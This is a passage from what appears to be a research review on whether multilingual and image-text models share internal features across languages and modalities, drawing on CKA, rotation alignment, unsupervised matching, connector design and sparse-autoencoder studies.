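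The researchers first compared which sentences each model represents as similar. If the English model places two sentences close together, the French model should do the same with their translations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures this agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, and rotating either set of vectors doesn't change it. Across 36 pairs of languages, CKA averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled them. Agreement was higher for English and German (0.82) than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64), and it increased with the amount of training text. Five larger models from different research groups averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling.

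A few strong directions can make CKA high, so Zhou and colleagues also looked for a single rotation that would turn one model's vectors into the other's. They used translations for this, about 4,000 sentence pairs for each pair of languages, but only after the models were finished, so no model trained on them. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so it can't create structural similarity that wasn't already there.

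On new sentences, the right translation ranked first 88.7% of the time after the rotation and 0.2% of the time without it. The models therefore had matched features but almost no shared ones. More flexible mappings reproduced the target vectors more accurately but retrieved fewer translations, about 81%.

The rotation also carried facts between models. The researchers gave the English model a prompt about the capital of one country and the German model a prompt about the capital of another. They then replaced the German model's vectors at the country's name with rotated vectors from the English model. They counted this as a success if it raised the probability of the capital that answered the English prompt. The replacement succeeded in 85% of cases for German and in at least 66% for each of the other four languages. Vectors from the same model succeeded in 76% to 98% of cases, and random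 vectors succeeded in about half.

Raising a probability is easier than changing the model's answer, and the researchers chose the layers that worked best for each language. Even so, the rotation they had fitted on whole sentences also worked for single words in a different task.

### What could cause sharing without pairs

Speakers of different languages use words for the same thing in similar ways. *Dog* and *Hund* both appear near words for barking, leashes and owners, so a model that learns from context can give each word a similar set of neighbours. This would explain why separately trained models have similar structures, but it would not make them use the same directions.

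Shared tokens are another possible explanation. Names, numbers and words such as "DNA" look the same in many languages, and could help a model align its representations of other words across languages. Leino and Tiedemann found that even an untrained network gave translations more similar representations than random sentence pairs, possibly because of shared tokens.

Multilingual BERT learned to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia articles from 104 languages. Its training included no translation pairs, but developers could teach it a task in English and then use it for that task in other languages. Early researchers expected tokens shared between languages to explain much of this.

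K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, tested the role of shared tokens by replacing every character of English Wikipedia with a different symbol. The resulting "Fake-English" kept the grammar and content of English but shared no tokens with any other language. They trained small two-language models, taught each one natural language inference in one of its languages and tested it in the other. Replacing English with Fake-English reduced accuracy by only 1.4 points for Spanish, 0.5 for Hindi and 0.7 for Russian.

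They then removed other similarities. Shuffling the words within each sentence lowered Spanish accuracy from 70.9% to 62.5%, although some of the loss may have come from the model learning both languages less well. Replacing the Spanish text with random words, drawn at the frequencies of real Spanish, reduced accuracy to 35.4%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Word frequencies alone are therefore not enough for transfer, but keeping the same words together in each sentence preserves much of it.

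Using one network for both languages could produce shared features that similar usage alone does not. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) trained eight-layer models on two languages and gave each language its own copy of some layers. The table shows the models' accuracy on natural language inference in three languages after they learned the task in English.

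| Change to the two-language model | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 68.7% | 68.3% |
| No tokens in common | 72.1% | 67.5% | 67.7% |
| Separate layers 1 to 3 | 72.4% | 65.0% | 63.1% |
| Separate layers 1 to 6 | 61.9% | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| Separate word embeddings and layers 1 to 6 | 51.6% | 35.8% | 34.4% |

Removing shared tokens did little harm, but separating most of the layers almost eliminated transfer to Russian and Chinese. The content of the training text mattered less than sharing layers. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 points when the English text came from Wikipedia and the other language's text came from the wider web.

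In the same work, Wu, Conneau and colleagues found that a rotation could align separately trained BERT models, and Zhou and colleagues later confirmed this for newer models. Languages can therefore keep their similar structure even when transfer between them is lost. Together, the results suggest that similar usage gives each language much the same arrangement of concepts, and that a shared network aligns these arrangements.

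A network trained on several languages could develop shared features because they let it reuse in one language what it has learned in another. Suppose an upper layer has learned from English to predict barking whenever the direction for "dog" is active. If *Hund* activates the same direction, that prediction carries over to German, and the layer only has to produce the German word for barking. Otherwise, the network has to learn the connection again.

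Wu, Conneau and colleagues attribute the sharing to the models' limited capacity, and Leino and Tiedemann mention the same possibility. If limited capacity were the main cause, the smallest models should share the most, but K and colleagues found the opposite. In their 12-layer models, accuracy was lower in Russian than in Fake-English by 18.9 points with 4 million parameters and by 13.3 points with 133 million. Doubling the size of the larger model made little difference (14.2 points).

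Depth mattered more. With the number of parameters held roughly constant, the difference between the two languages fell from 21.6 points in a one-layer model to 11.3 in a 24-layer model. These results don't rule out an effect of capacity, because very small or shallow models may be unable to form the abstract concepts that languages could share. They suggest that sharing depends on what a model can learn as well as on how limited its capacity is.

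### Shared features in a large language model

Good transfer between languages doesn't prove that a model has shared features, and K and colleagues found a sign that sharing in their models was incomplete. When they tested inference with the first sentence in Fake-English and the second in Spanish, accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 78.5% when both were in Fake-English and 70.9% when both were in Spanish. If the features were fully shared, mixing the languages should lower accuracy only slightly. K and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to match words or phrases in the two sentences, which would be harder across languages.

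In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic (2025) asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages and examined which features became active. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, rather than separate, matching features for each language. They contributed to the answer by triggering a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

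The accompanying paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes a mixture of language-specific and language-independent circuits (groups of features that work together). The language-independent circuits were more prominent in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. This is further evidence against the idea that languages share features simply because the model lacks room for separate ones, since the larger model has more room. Both publications show that languages share features, but neither compares models trained with and without translations, so they don't show that the sharing arose without translation pairs.

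### Where translation pairs matter more

Translation pairs make a much larger difference to encoders that match sentences. Krasner and colleagues found this with XLM-R, although its training data already included text in many languages. According to Bandarkar and colleagues, developers still routinely train multilingual encoders with a contrastive loss on translations.

These results are consistent with Leino and Tiedemann's because the two kinds of model have different tasks. A language model must keep track of which language it is writing, or it would continue a Finnish sentence in English. Its internal vectors can therefore contain strong features for the language as well as shared features for the meaning. Retrieval compares whole vectors, so the language features can outweigh the shared ones. Unlike next-token prediction, a contrastive loss on translations trains the encoder to make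 the meaning stand out.

A loss that uses translations directly can also help a language model. Bandarkar and colleagues worked with models in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. They continued training four such models on text in seven languages, with a penalty when an English sentence and its translation used different experts. Compared with the same training without it, the penalty raised average test scores in 13 of 14 combinations of model and language and left the other unchanged. The mean gain was 0.9 points. The models' internal vectors also became more similar across languages, even though the penalty applied only to the routers. Translations can thus strengthen sharing that already exists, particularly when the loss rewards alignment instead of treating the pairs as more text to predict.

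### Which causes apply to images

Images have no tokens in common with text, apart from any writing in the picture. This is a minor difference from pairs of languages, since removing the tokens two languages have in common hardly affects how much they come to share features.

The lack of a common network matters more. CLIP's image and text encoders share no layers, so they resemble the two-language models with separate layers, or even two models each trained on one language. Models that process images and text in one network are closer to the multilingual case.

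Images and text also share some patterns of use. Sinks and stoves appear together both in photographs of kitchens and in texts about kitchens. But photographs also show textures and lighting that people rarely write about, and texts discuss things that no photograph can show. If the overlap is large enough, it should be possible to match images with text without any captioned images, by comparing the internal structure of each.

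### Matching languages and matching images without pairs

In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau, Lample and colleagues aligned the word vectors of two languages without using translations. They started with vectors trained separately on each language's Wikipedia. They then trained a network to distinguish rotated vectors of the first language from vectors of the second, while adjusting the rotation to make this as hard as possible. Once the two sets roughly overlapped, they used the most reliable matches among common words as a provisional dictionary to refine the rotation.

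Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, attempted the same for images. For each category, such as cats or airplanes, they averaged the vectors of many images and, separately, the vectors of several texts that name the category. They then looked for the assignment of names to image categories that best preserved the distances between categories. If cats are closer to dogs than to airplanes among the images, the same should hold among the names. Their most successful image model, DINOv2, was trained on images alone.

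| What the method matched | Number of candidates | Correct without pairs | Correct with a 5,000-word dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish words to English | 200,000 | 83.3% | 82.9% |
| English words to German | 200,000 | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| English words to Russian | 200,000 | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| English words to Chinese | 200,000 | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| Image categories to names, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 80% | – |
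| Image categories to names, CINIC-10 | 10 | 100% | – |

The similar percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing would be right 10% of the time for the images and almost never for the words. Matching the ten categories is still an achievement, since there are about 3.6 million ways to assign ten names. However, people had already sorted the images into categories, which made the task easier. When software grouped the CIFAR-10 images instead, the best combination of models labelled 51.1% of them correctly.

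Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers found that accuracy fell with larger sets of categories, even though they had used the correct answers to choose sets that images and text represent similarly. Some categories had different neighbours in images than in text, which made the matching worse. They add that a concept such as "freedom of speech" may appear in only one modality.

Matching languages without pairs can also fail. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) found that the method of Conneau and colleagues got 0% of words right for English and Finnish, even with 1.7 billion words of Finnish text. About one run in ten did much better, which suggests that a good rotation exists but is hard to find. *A Discriminative Latent-Variable Model for Bilingual Lexicon Induction* (2018) supports this. Its method failed on the same two languages when it started from 25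 word pairs, but succeeded when it started from words spelled identically in both. Leino and Tiedemann's models also aligned English and Finnish without added pairs. A match can therefore fail because of a poor search, even when the languages share structure.

The same is true of images, and better search methods have improved on the 2025 results. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) matched individual COCO photographs with individual captions. Their method first matched clusters of images with clusters of texts, then refined a rotation. On average, 15.4% of wrong captions ranked above the right one, compared with 50% for guessing and 0.06% for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs. They describe the match as coarse because it recovers the general subject of a photograph but usually not its exact caption.

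*From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by combining seven configurations of image encoders into one space and three text encoders into another before looking for the rotation. This reduced the share of wrong captions ranked above the right one from 14.57% to 0.99%. Matching each image encoder with each text encoder separately failed in 68 of 105 attempts, while the combined version never failed. For one difficult pair of encoders, combining did slightly better with no known image-caption pairs (1.98%) than separate matching with 1,000 (2.27%).

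Independently trained image and text models thus have more structure in common than the ten-category experiments suggested. But at 0.99%, about 400 wrong captions in the test collection of 40,504 still rank ahead of the right one. Yin and colleagues also found CKA values between 0.48 and 0.68 for individual image and text encoders, lower than the average of 0.78 that Zhou and colleagues found for languages, though the two studies used different data and models. Since all these methods look for a rotation, their success is evidence that the models have matching features, but not that they share features.

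### The consequence for the argument from languages to images

Languages seem to share features more because they organise concepts alike and pass through the same network than because translations pair text with the same meaning. Adding translations hardly changed the models trained by Leino and Tiedemann, and separately trained models have similar structures even with no translations in their training data. The success of multilingual models is therefore weak evidence for what captions will do in a model with two encoders.

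The argument could be rebuilt on this explanation, so that images and text should come to share a feature when the concept has similar neighbours in both and one network processes both. "Dog" is a good candidate, but the angle of a dog's ear is not, because that detail seldom has neighbours in text. This version doesn't predict shared directions for CLIP, which uses separate networks for images and text.

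Aligning images with text depends more on paired data than aligning languages does. A multilingual model aligns its languages through a shared network, and even separately learned word vectors gain little from a dictionary when the languages are as close as Spanish and English. An image encoder trained separately from text learns features that only roughly resemble those of text, so it depends on captions for the finer correspondences, and captions leave out much of the detail those correspondences require.

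## How captions attach images to a language model

CLIP can match a photograph with a caption but can't write captions. Models that describe photographs or answer questions about them usually combine an image encoder with a language model already trained on text. Images and text then pass through the same layers, which seems to matter a great deal for sharing representations between languages. However, the language model forms its features from text before it receives any images.

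### From a photograph to a caption

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, describe the usual construction:

1. An image encoder divides the photograph into a grid of patches and computes a vector $v_i$ for each patch.
2. A connector, which can be a single matrix or a small network, turns the encoder's output into vectors $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of the length that the language model expects.
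3. The language model receives these image vectors together with the vectors for the text tokens, and processes the whole sequence. Text tokens that come after the image can draw on it through attention.

Training then uses the captioning loss, which rewards predicting the caption. Unlike CLIP's loss, it never compares an image vector with a text vector. Bandarkar and colleagues note that developers now connect images to generative models mainly through this kind of prediction.

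### Frozen and trainable parts

Developers can freeze any of the three parts, which means that training leaves its weights unchanged. The gradient, which measures how a small change in each number would affect the loss, still passes through frozen layers to reach the parts before them. If the connector is a single matrix $W$, so that $p_i = Wv_i$, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_i g_i\, v_i^{\top}, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}$$

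Computing $g_i$ means propagating the error back from the caption tokens through every layer of the language model to image vector $i$. Training therefore adjusts the connector until its output makes this particular language model produce the right caption. One easy way for the connector to do this is to activate directions that text already uses, because the layers above already turn them into the right words.

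If the language model is also trainable, the same error changes its weights. Training can then either move the image vectors towards existing text features or adapt the language model to image vectors in a new form, which could create separate features for images. If the image encoder is trainable as well, the gradient continues into it, so the captions influence what it extracts from the photograph.

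Freezing the language model doesn't guarantee shared features, because the loss depends only on the output, and many different input vectors might produce the same words. Soft prompts are input vectors that training adjusts directly to make a language model perform a task. Krojer and colleagues cite earlier work in which only some soft prompts resembled meaningful words.

### Joining a space that text has organised

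A multilingual model usually learns its features for two languages together from the start of training. In the construction above, the language model already has a direction for "dog", with links to barking and leashes, before training on images begins. Freezing the language model fixes that direction, so any alignment has to come from changes to the image vectors. CLIP's original training, by contrast, updates both the image encoder and the text encoder.

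A multilingual model trained mostly on one language is a closer comparison. Wu and colleagues studied such models with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer to find the closest word. When Llama-3, which learned mostly from English, processed Chinese text, its vectors between layers 17 and 31 were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese word. In Baichuan-2, which learned mostly from Chinese, English text passed through a stage where its vectors were closer to Chinese. The dominant language seems to provide directions that the other language uses, and text could do the same for images.

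Shared representations don't require a dominant language, however. BLOOM was trained on a more balanced mixture of languages and had no clearly dominant one in its middle layers, but it still represented translations more similarly than unrelated sentences. The comparison with images is also incomplete, because even a minority language helps to train the whole network, while images don't affect the weights of a frozen language model.

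### Text features that respond to images

In 2024, Anthropic found features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that respond both to images of a thing and to its name in many languages. They include features for cities, people and chemical elements. Anthropic found them using a sparse autoencoder trained only on text, although Claude 3 Sonnet itself can process images.

Training the autoencoder only on text avoids one of the problems with the CLIP studies, where an autoencoder trained on both modalities might split a concept or merge two directions into one, because the text-trained autoencoder can't fit its directions to images. An image direction at an angle to the text direction could still activate the text feature, but more weakly. Activation is therefore good evidence that the two directions overlap, but not that they are identical. A text-trained autoencoder is also unlikely to learn features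 for things that only images contain, so it can't measure how much of an image the shared features account for.

Wu and colleagues gave LLaVA, an image encoder connected to a language model, pictures in plain red, green, blue or black. In some middle layers, more than 20% of the image patches had representations closer to the correct colour word than to any other word in the vocabulary.

They then altered the internal vectors of a second model, Chameleon. Each picture contained two colours, and the researchers replaced the vectors for one of them with a vector computed from the output directions of English colour words. Chameleon then had to name both colours. The replacement reliably changed the answer for the altered part, whereas it should have affected both answers if it had simply made the model more likely to write the new word. This suggests that the model can use a word's direction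 as if it came from the image.

Chameleon learned from images and text together, so this experiment doesn't show that a connector trained on captions would have the same effect. Captions also mention colours fairly often, so the result may not extend to visual details that people rarely write about.

### Where image vectors begin to resemble text

Researchers disagree about how early in the language model this resemblance appears. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) joined a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 model with a single trainable matrix. They trained the matrix on 595,000 image-caption pairs and then on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers about images.

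Because the language model hadn't changed, researchers could study it with existing autoencoders trained on its text features. At each layer, they measured how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the image vectors and how many features it needed. They also asked GPT-4o whether the descriptions of the three strongest features matched anything in the image. All three measures suggested that text features begin to describe images well at layer 18 of 26.

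Krojer and colleagues instead looked for similar text vectors at any layer. They ran about 3 million short descriptions of image regions through each language model and stored vectors for individual words in context. For each image vector, they found the five closest stored vectors. They used GPT-5 to classify whether any of the five words related to the patch or to something elsewhere in the image. Its classifications matched human judgments 84% of the time.

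On average across the 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of image vectors had a related word among the five. The logit lens found a related word for only 24%, so the colour results from Wu and colleagues may understate the resemblance between image vectors and text. Nine of the models used a frozen language model and a connector trained only on captions. Image vectors entering these models at the first layer already resembled text vectors, usually those from middle layers such as 8 or 16.

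In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), Wybitul, Rando and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from words to pictures. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 and gradually altered a grey picture until its vector pointed the same way. They then asked GPT-5 what the picture showed. When given a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals and 70% of the seasons in pictures made from layer 1. Without the hint, it reliably recognised only animals. These figures are lower bounds, because a failure could mean that the search for a picture went wrong.

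| Study | Language model | What it compared | Where images resemble text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Gemma 2, frozen | Image vectors with text features at the same layer | Around layer 18 of 26 |
| Krojer and colleagues, main experiments | OLMo, Llama 3 and Qwen2, frozen | Direction of image vectors with text vectors from any layer | From the input, mostly to text from middle layers |
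| Wybitul and colleagues | Gemma 3 | Direction at the same layer, after subtracting typical values | From layer 1 of 34 for some concepts |

The first two results may be compatible. An image vector that enters the language model resembling middle-layer text will differ from the early-layer text on which the autoencoder was trained. Length may also matter. Krojer and colleagues found that image vectors were often 10 to 100 times longer than text vectors. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text could reconstruct such a vector badly even if it pointed in a suitable direction, whereas the other two methods ignore length. Krojer and colleagues didn't measure Gemma 2, the model that Venhoff and colleagues used, so the length explanation remains untested for that model.

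These results don't show that images and words have the same directions. Krojer and colleagues found that in several models, the cosine similarity between image vectors and their closest text vectors at layer 16 clustered around 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4. A similarity of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees. An image vector contains many features, so it could share a feature for "dog" with text despite the large angle. But finding the closest word, like retrieval, only tests whether that word is closer than the others, so matched features could give the same result without being shared.

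### One feature with two meanings

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) examined individual features in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained autoencoders on image and text vectors together at four layers. For each feature, a language model separately summarised the images and the text that activated it, then judged whether the two summaries were consistent.

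They compared an ordinary autoencoder with a structured one that groups neighbouring, related patches into regions. The structured autoencoder's loss encourages each feature to respond throughout one region rather than in scattered patches.

| Layer | Active for both modalities, ordinary | Consistent meaning among these, ordinary | Active for both modalities, structured | Consistent meaning among these, structured |
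|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% | 29.4% | 72.1% | 33.7% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 32.7% | 48.2% | 36.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% | 32.2% | 40.4% | 34.8% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 30.8% | 54.9% | 31.9% |

Most of the ordinary autoencoder's features respond to both images and text, unlike the features that similar autoencoders find in CLIP. But fewer than a third of them represent the same concept in both, so responding to both is not enough to show that a feature is shared. For example, one feature responds to dogs in pictures and to words such as "puppy", while another responds to pugs in pictures but to the word "umpire" in text.

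With the structured autoencoder, a larger share of the features active in both modalities had a consistent meaning, but fewer features were active in both. Multiplying the percentages gives the share of all interpretable features that are active in both modalities and have a consistent meaning. This share fell from 21.9% to 14.1% at layer 15. It rose only at layer 5, from 22.7% to 24.3%. The higher consistency rate therefore doesn't mean that the method found more shared concepts.

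These percentages may understate sharing in the model itself. Features were much less coherent for images than for text, so some summaries may have disagreed because the autoencoder mixed several visual concepts. The study also covers only one model and doesn't vary its training data.

### The same task through different components

A model could represent images and text in similar directions but still process them with different parts of its network. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tested this in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They wrote image and text versions of five tasks, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words.

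For each form, they identified a circuit, a small set of components that could reproduce at least 80% of the model's score for how strongly it favours the right answer. They divided each circuit into three parts, which process the image or list, the question, and the final position where the answer appears. They then measured the overlap between the image and text versions on a scale where 0% is the overlap expected by chance and 100% is complete overlap.

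The average overlap was 18%. It was almost zero for the components that process the image or list, 12% for the question and 38% for the answer. The low figure for the question is surprising, since its words were nearly the same in both forms.

Different components can still perform the same function. Swapping the question parts of the two circuits, or the answer parts, hardly affected performance. Swapping the parts that process the image or list reduced performance to about the level of randomly chosen components. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the main difference is in how the models process the image itself, before using it to answer the question.

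Low overlap between components shows that passing images and text through one network doesn't make the model process them the same way. Gemma 3's language model learned from images during its initial training, so training on images early doesn't guarantee shared circuits either. The two modalities may still share features, because different components can read from and write to the same directions.

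### How the training data affects sharing

To connect images with text, developers train models on captions, questions about images, and documents with pictures between paragraphs. Some models learn from images and text together from the start.

Training on questions about images can make a model represent details that captions leave out. In the earlier example with 8 objects, 4 colours and 4 backgrounds, a caption shares an average of 4 bits with its image but never mentions the background. Suppose each training question is about one of these three properties, chosen at random. An answer carries 3 bits if the question is about the object and 2 if it is about the colour or background, for an average of 2.3. This is less than a caption provides, but over many questions the model has to represent all 7 bits. But if someone writes the questions from captions without looking at the images, the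 questions will leave out the same details.

Documents that mix images and text may provide names and background facts, as Wikipedia captions do. But the model may already be able to predict those facts from the surrounding paragraphs, so the image helps less. If an article has already mentioned the Eiffel Tower several times, for example, a picture of it does little to help the model predict its name.

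Krojer and colleagues varied the training, using OLMo with CLIP's image encoder. Their original captions averaged 167 words and nine sentences. One alternative kept only the first sentence of each caption. Another replaced the captions with questions about where an object was, which the model had to answer with "top" or "bottom".

| Training | Image vectors with a related word among the closest five | Average number of those words shared with the original model |
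|---|---|---|
| Original captions | 72.3% | – |
| Original captions, different random start | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Original captions, single-matrix connector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| First sentence only | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Original captions, trainable language model | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Top-or-bottom questions | 38.1% | 0.0 |
| Top-or-bottom questions, trainable language model | 42.1% | 0.0 |

Cutting the captions to one sentence made little difference. The score dropped by 2.5 points, which could easily be chance if the researchers judged only 100 patches per layer in each model, as they did for the main results. The measure also counts an image vector as a success if it is close to a single related word, such as "dog", so it would not detect the loss of finer details such as the dog's colour. The experiment shows that short captions are enough to connect images with relevant words, but not that they preserve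 as much of the image as long ones.

Replacing captions with questions about position had a much larger effect. The few words that still matched were mostly generic, such as "upper" and "background". A model has to find the named object to answer such questions reliably, but its image vectors don't have to resemble the object's name. Training on text about images is therefore not enough. The text also has to reward the model for expressing what the images show. More varied questions could do this, but the experiment didn't include them.

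Making the language model trainable raised the figure by 5.5 points, so the image vectors did not become less word-like. This is evidence that image vectors can be word-like even when the language model isn't frozen, though it comes from a single comparison.

Finished models are harder to compare. On the same measure, the Molmo models averaged 78% to 86%, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B between 55% and 62%, and two larger models between 33% and 35%. These models differ in size, language model and training data, so we can't tell from the numbers which data produces more sharing. Wu and colleagues found similarity between images and their captions in both LLaVA, which started from a text model, and Chameleon, but comparing these two models has the same limitation. To isolate the effect of mixed documents or early training on images, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models and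 examine their features.

### What happens to details that captions omit

The captioning loss doesn't reward a model for representing the kitchen behind a dog if captions never mention backgrounds. An image encoder may detect the kitchen anyway, but the connector could discard this information or pass it to the language model in a direction that doesn't affect the caption.

The connector's design determines whether it has to lose information about the image. For example, the image encoder DINOv2 turns a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each. A single matrix can convert each of these into a vector of 4,096 numbers without losing information. But some connectors summarise the whole picture in 32 vectors. Even if each vector has 4,096 numbers, the total falls from about 590,000 to 131,000, so the connector has to lose some information.

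In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared several connectors between the same frozen DINOv2 encoder and the same frozen language model, Vicuna-7B. They trained every connector only on image-caption pairs. COCO-QA contains questions about objects, numbers, colours and locations, while POPE contains questions about whether a particular object is present.

| Connector | COCO-QA | POPE |
|---|---|---|
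| 32 summary vectors | 17.7% | 59.3% |
| 64 summary vectors | 17.2% | 62.0% |
| Single matrix | 21.3% | 61.7% |
| Convolutional network | 23.9% | 73.9% |
| Rotation | 25.1% | 70.3% |
| Two-layer network | 33.5% | 66.8% |
| Groups of four patches merged | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| SAVERA | 36.1% | about 83% |

The connectors with 32 or 64 summary vectors did worst on COCO-QA, which is consistent with a loss of detail. But the single matrix, which can preserve everything, did only slightly better, so a connector's capacity doesn't explain all the differences. The connector also has to put the information in a form the language model can use. The rotation outperformed the single matrix on both tests, although a matrix could have learned the same rotation.

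SAVERA combines the connector's output with the original image features, choosing what to add according to the question. Its higher scores suggest that an ordinary connector loses useful information from those features or makes it hard to use. But SAVERA's additional networks and training objectives could explain some of the improvement. The scores also measure only task performance, so they don't show whether features are shared. COCO-QA's questions were generated from captions, so it is a weak test of details that captions omit.

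An image vector changes little after it enters a frozen language model. Krojer and colleagues found that its cosine similarity to the original vector often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while the similarity for text often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Much of the information from the connector may therefore remain available, though small details can still be lost at a similarity of 0.8. This conclusion doesn't apply to Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model on images, because the similarity there fell from 0.96 to 0.10.

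Nikankin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models have visual information they don't use well. They noticed that image vectors become more similar to matching text in later layers, after the model has begun using the image to process the question. They therefore saved the image vectors from a later layer and inserted them into an earlier layer when they ran the model again. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by an average of 4.6 points, closing about a third of the gap between the image and text versions.

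This procedure requires no further training and adds nothing to the image, so the model must already have had the information needed for the extra correct answers. Some of the gain may come from the additional computation or from choosing the layers that worked best. But the same procedure helped less with text in about 79% of cases, which suggests that image vectors benefit particularly from more processing. Gains in recalling facts about a pictured person or landmark were small, between 0.3 and 2.4 points.

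The tasks covered things that captions often mention, such as objects and colours, so they don't show whether details like lighting or the angle of a dog's ear survive. Researchers could test this by training simple classifiers to recognise such a detail from the outputs of the encoder, the connector and each layer of the language model. If a classifier succeeded on the encoder's output but failed on the connector's, the connector would have lost the detail or made it hard to recover. If classifiers succeeded at every stage but the model answered questions about the detail incorrectly, the detail would be present but unused. Repeating the test on models trained with and without captions that mention the detail would show how much of the problem comes from the captions.
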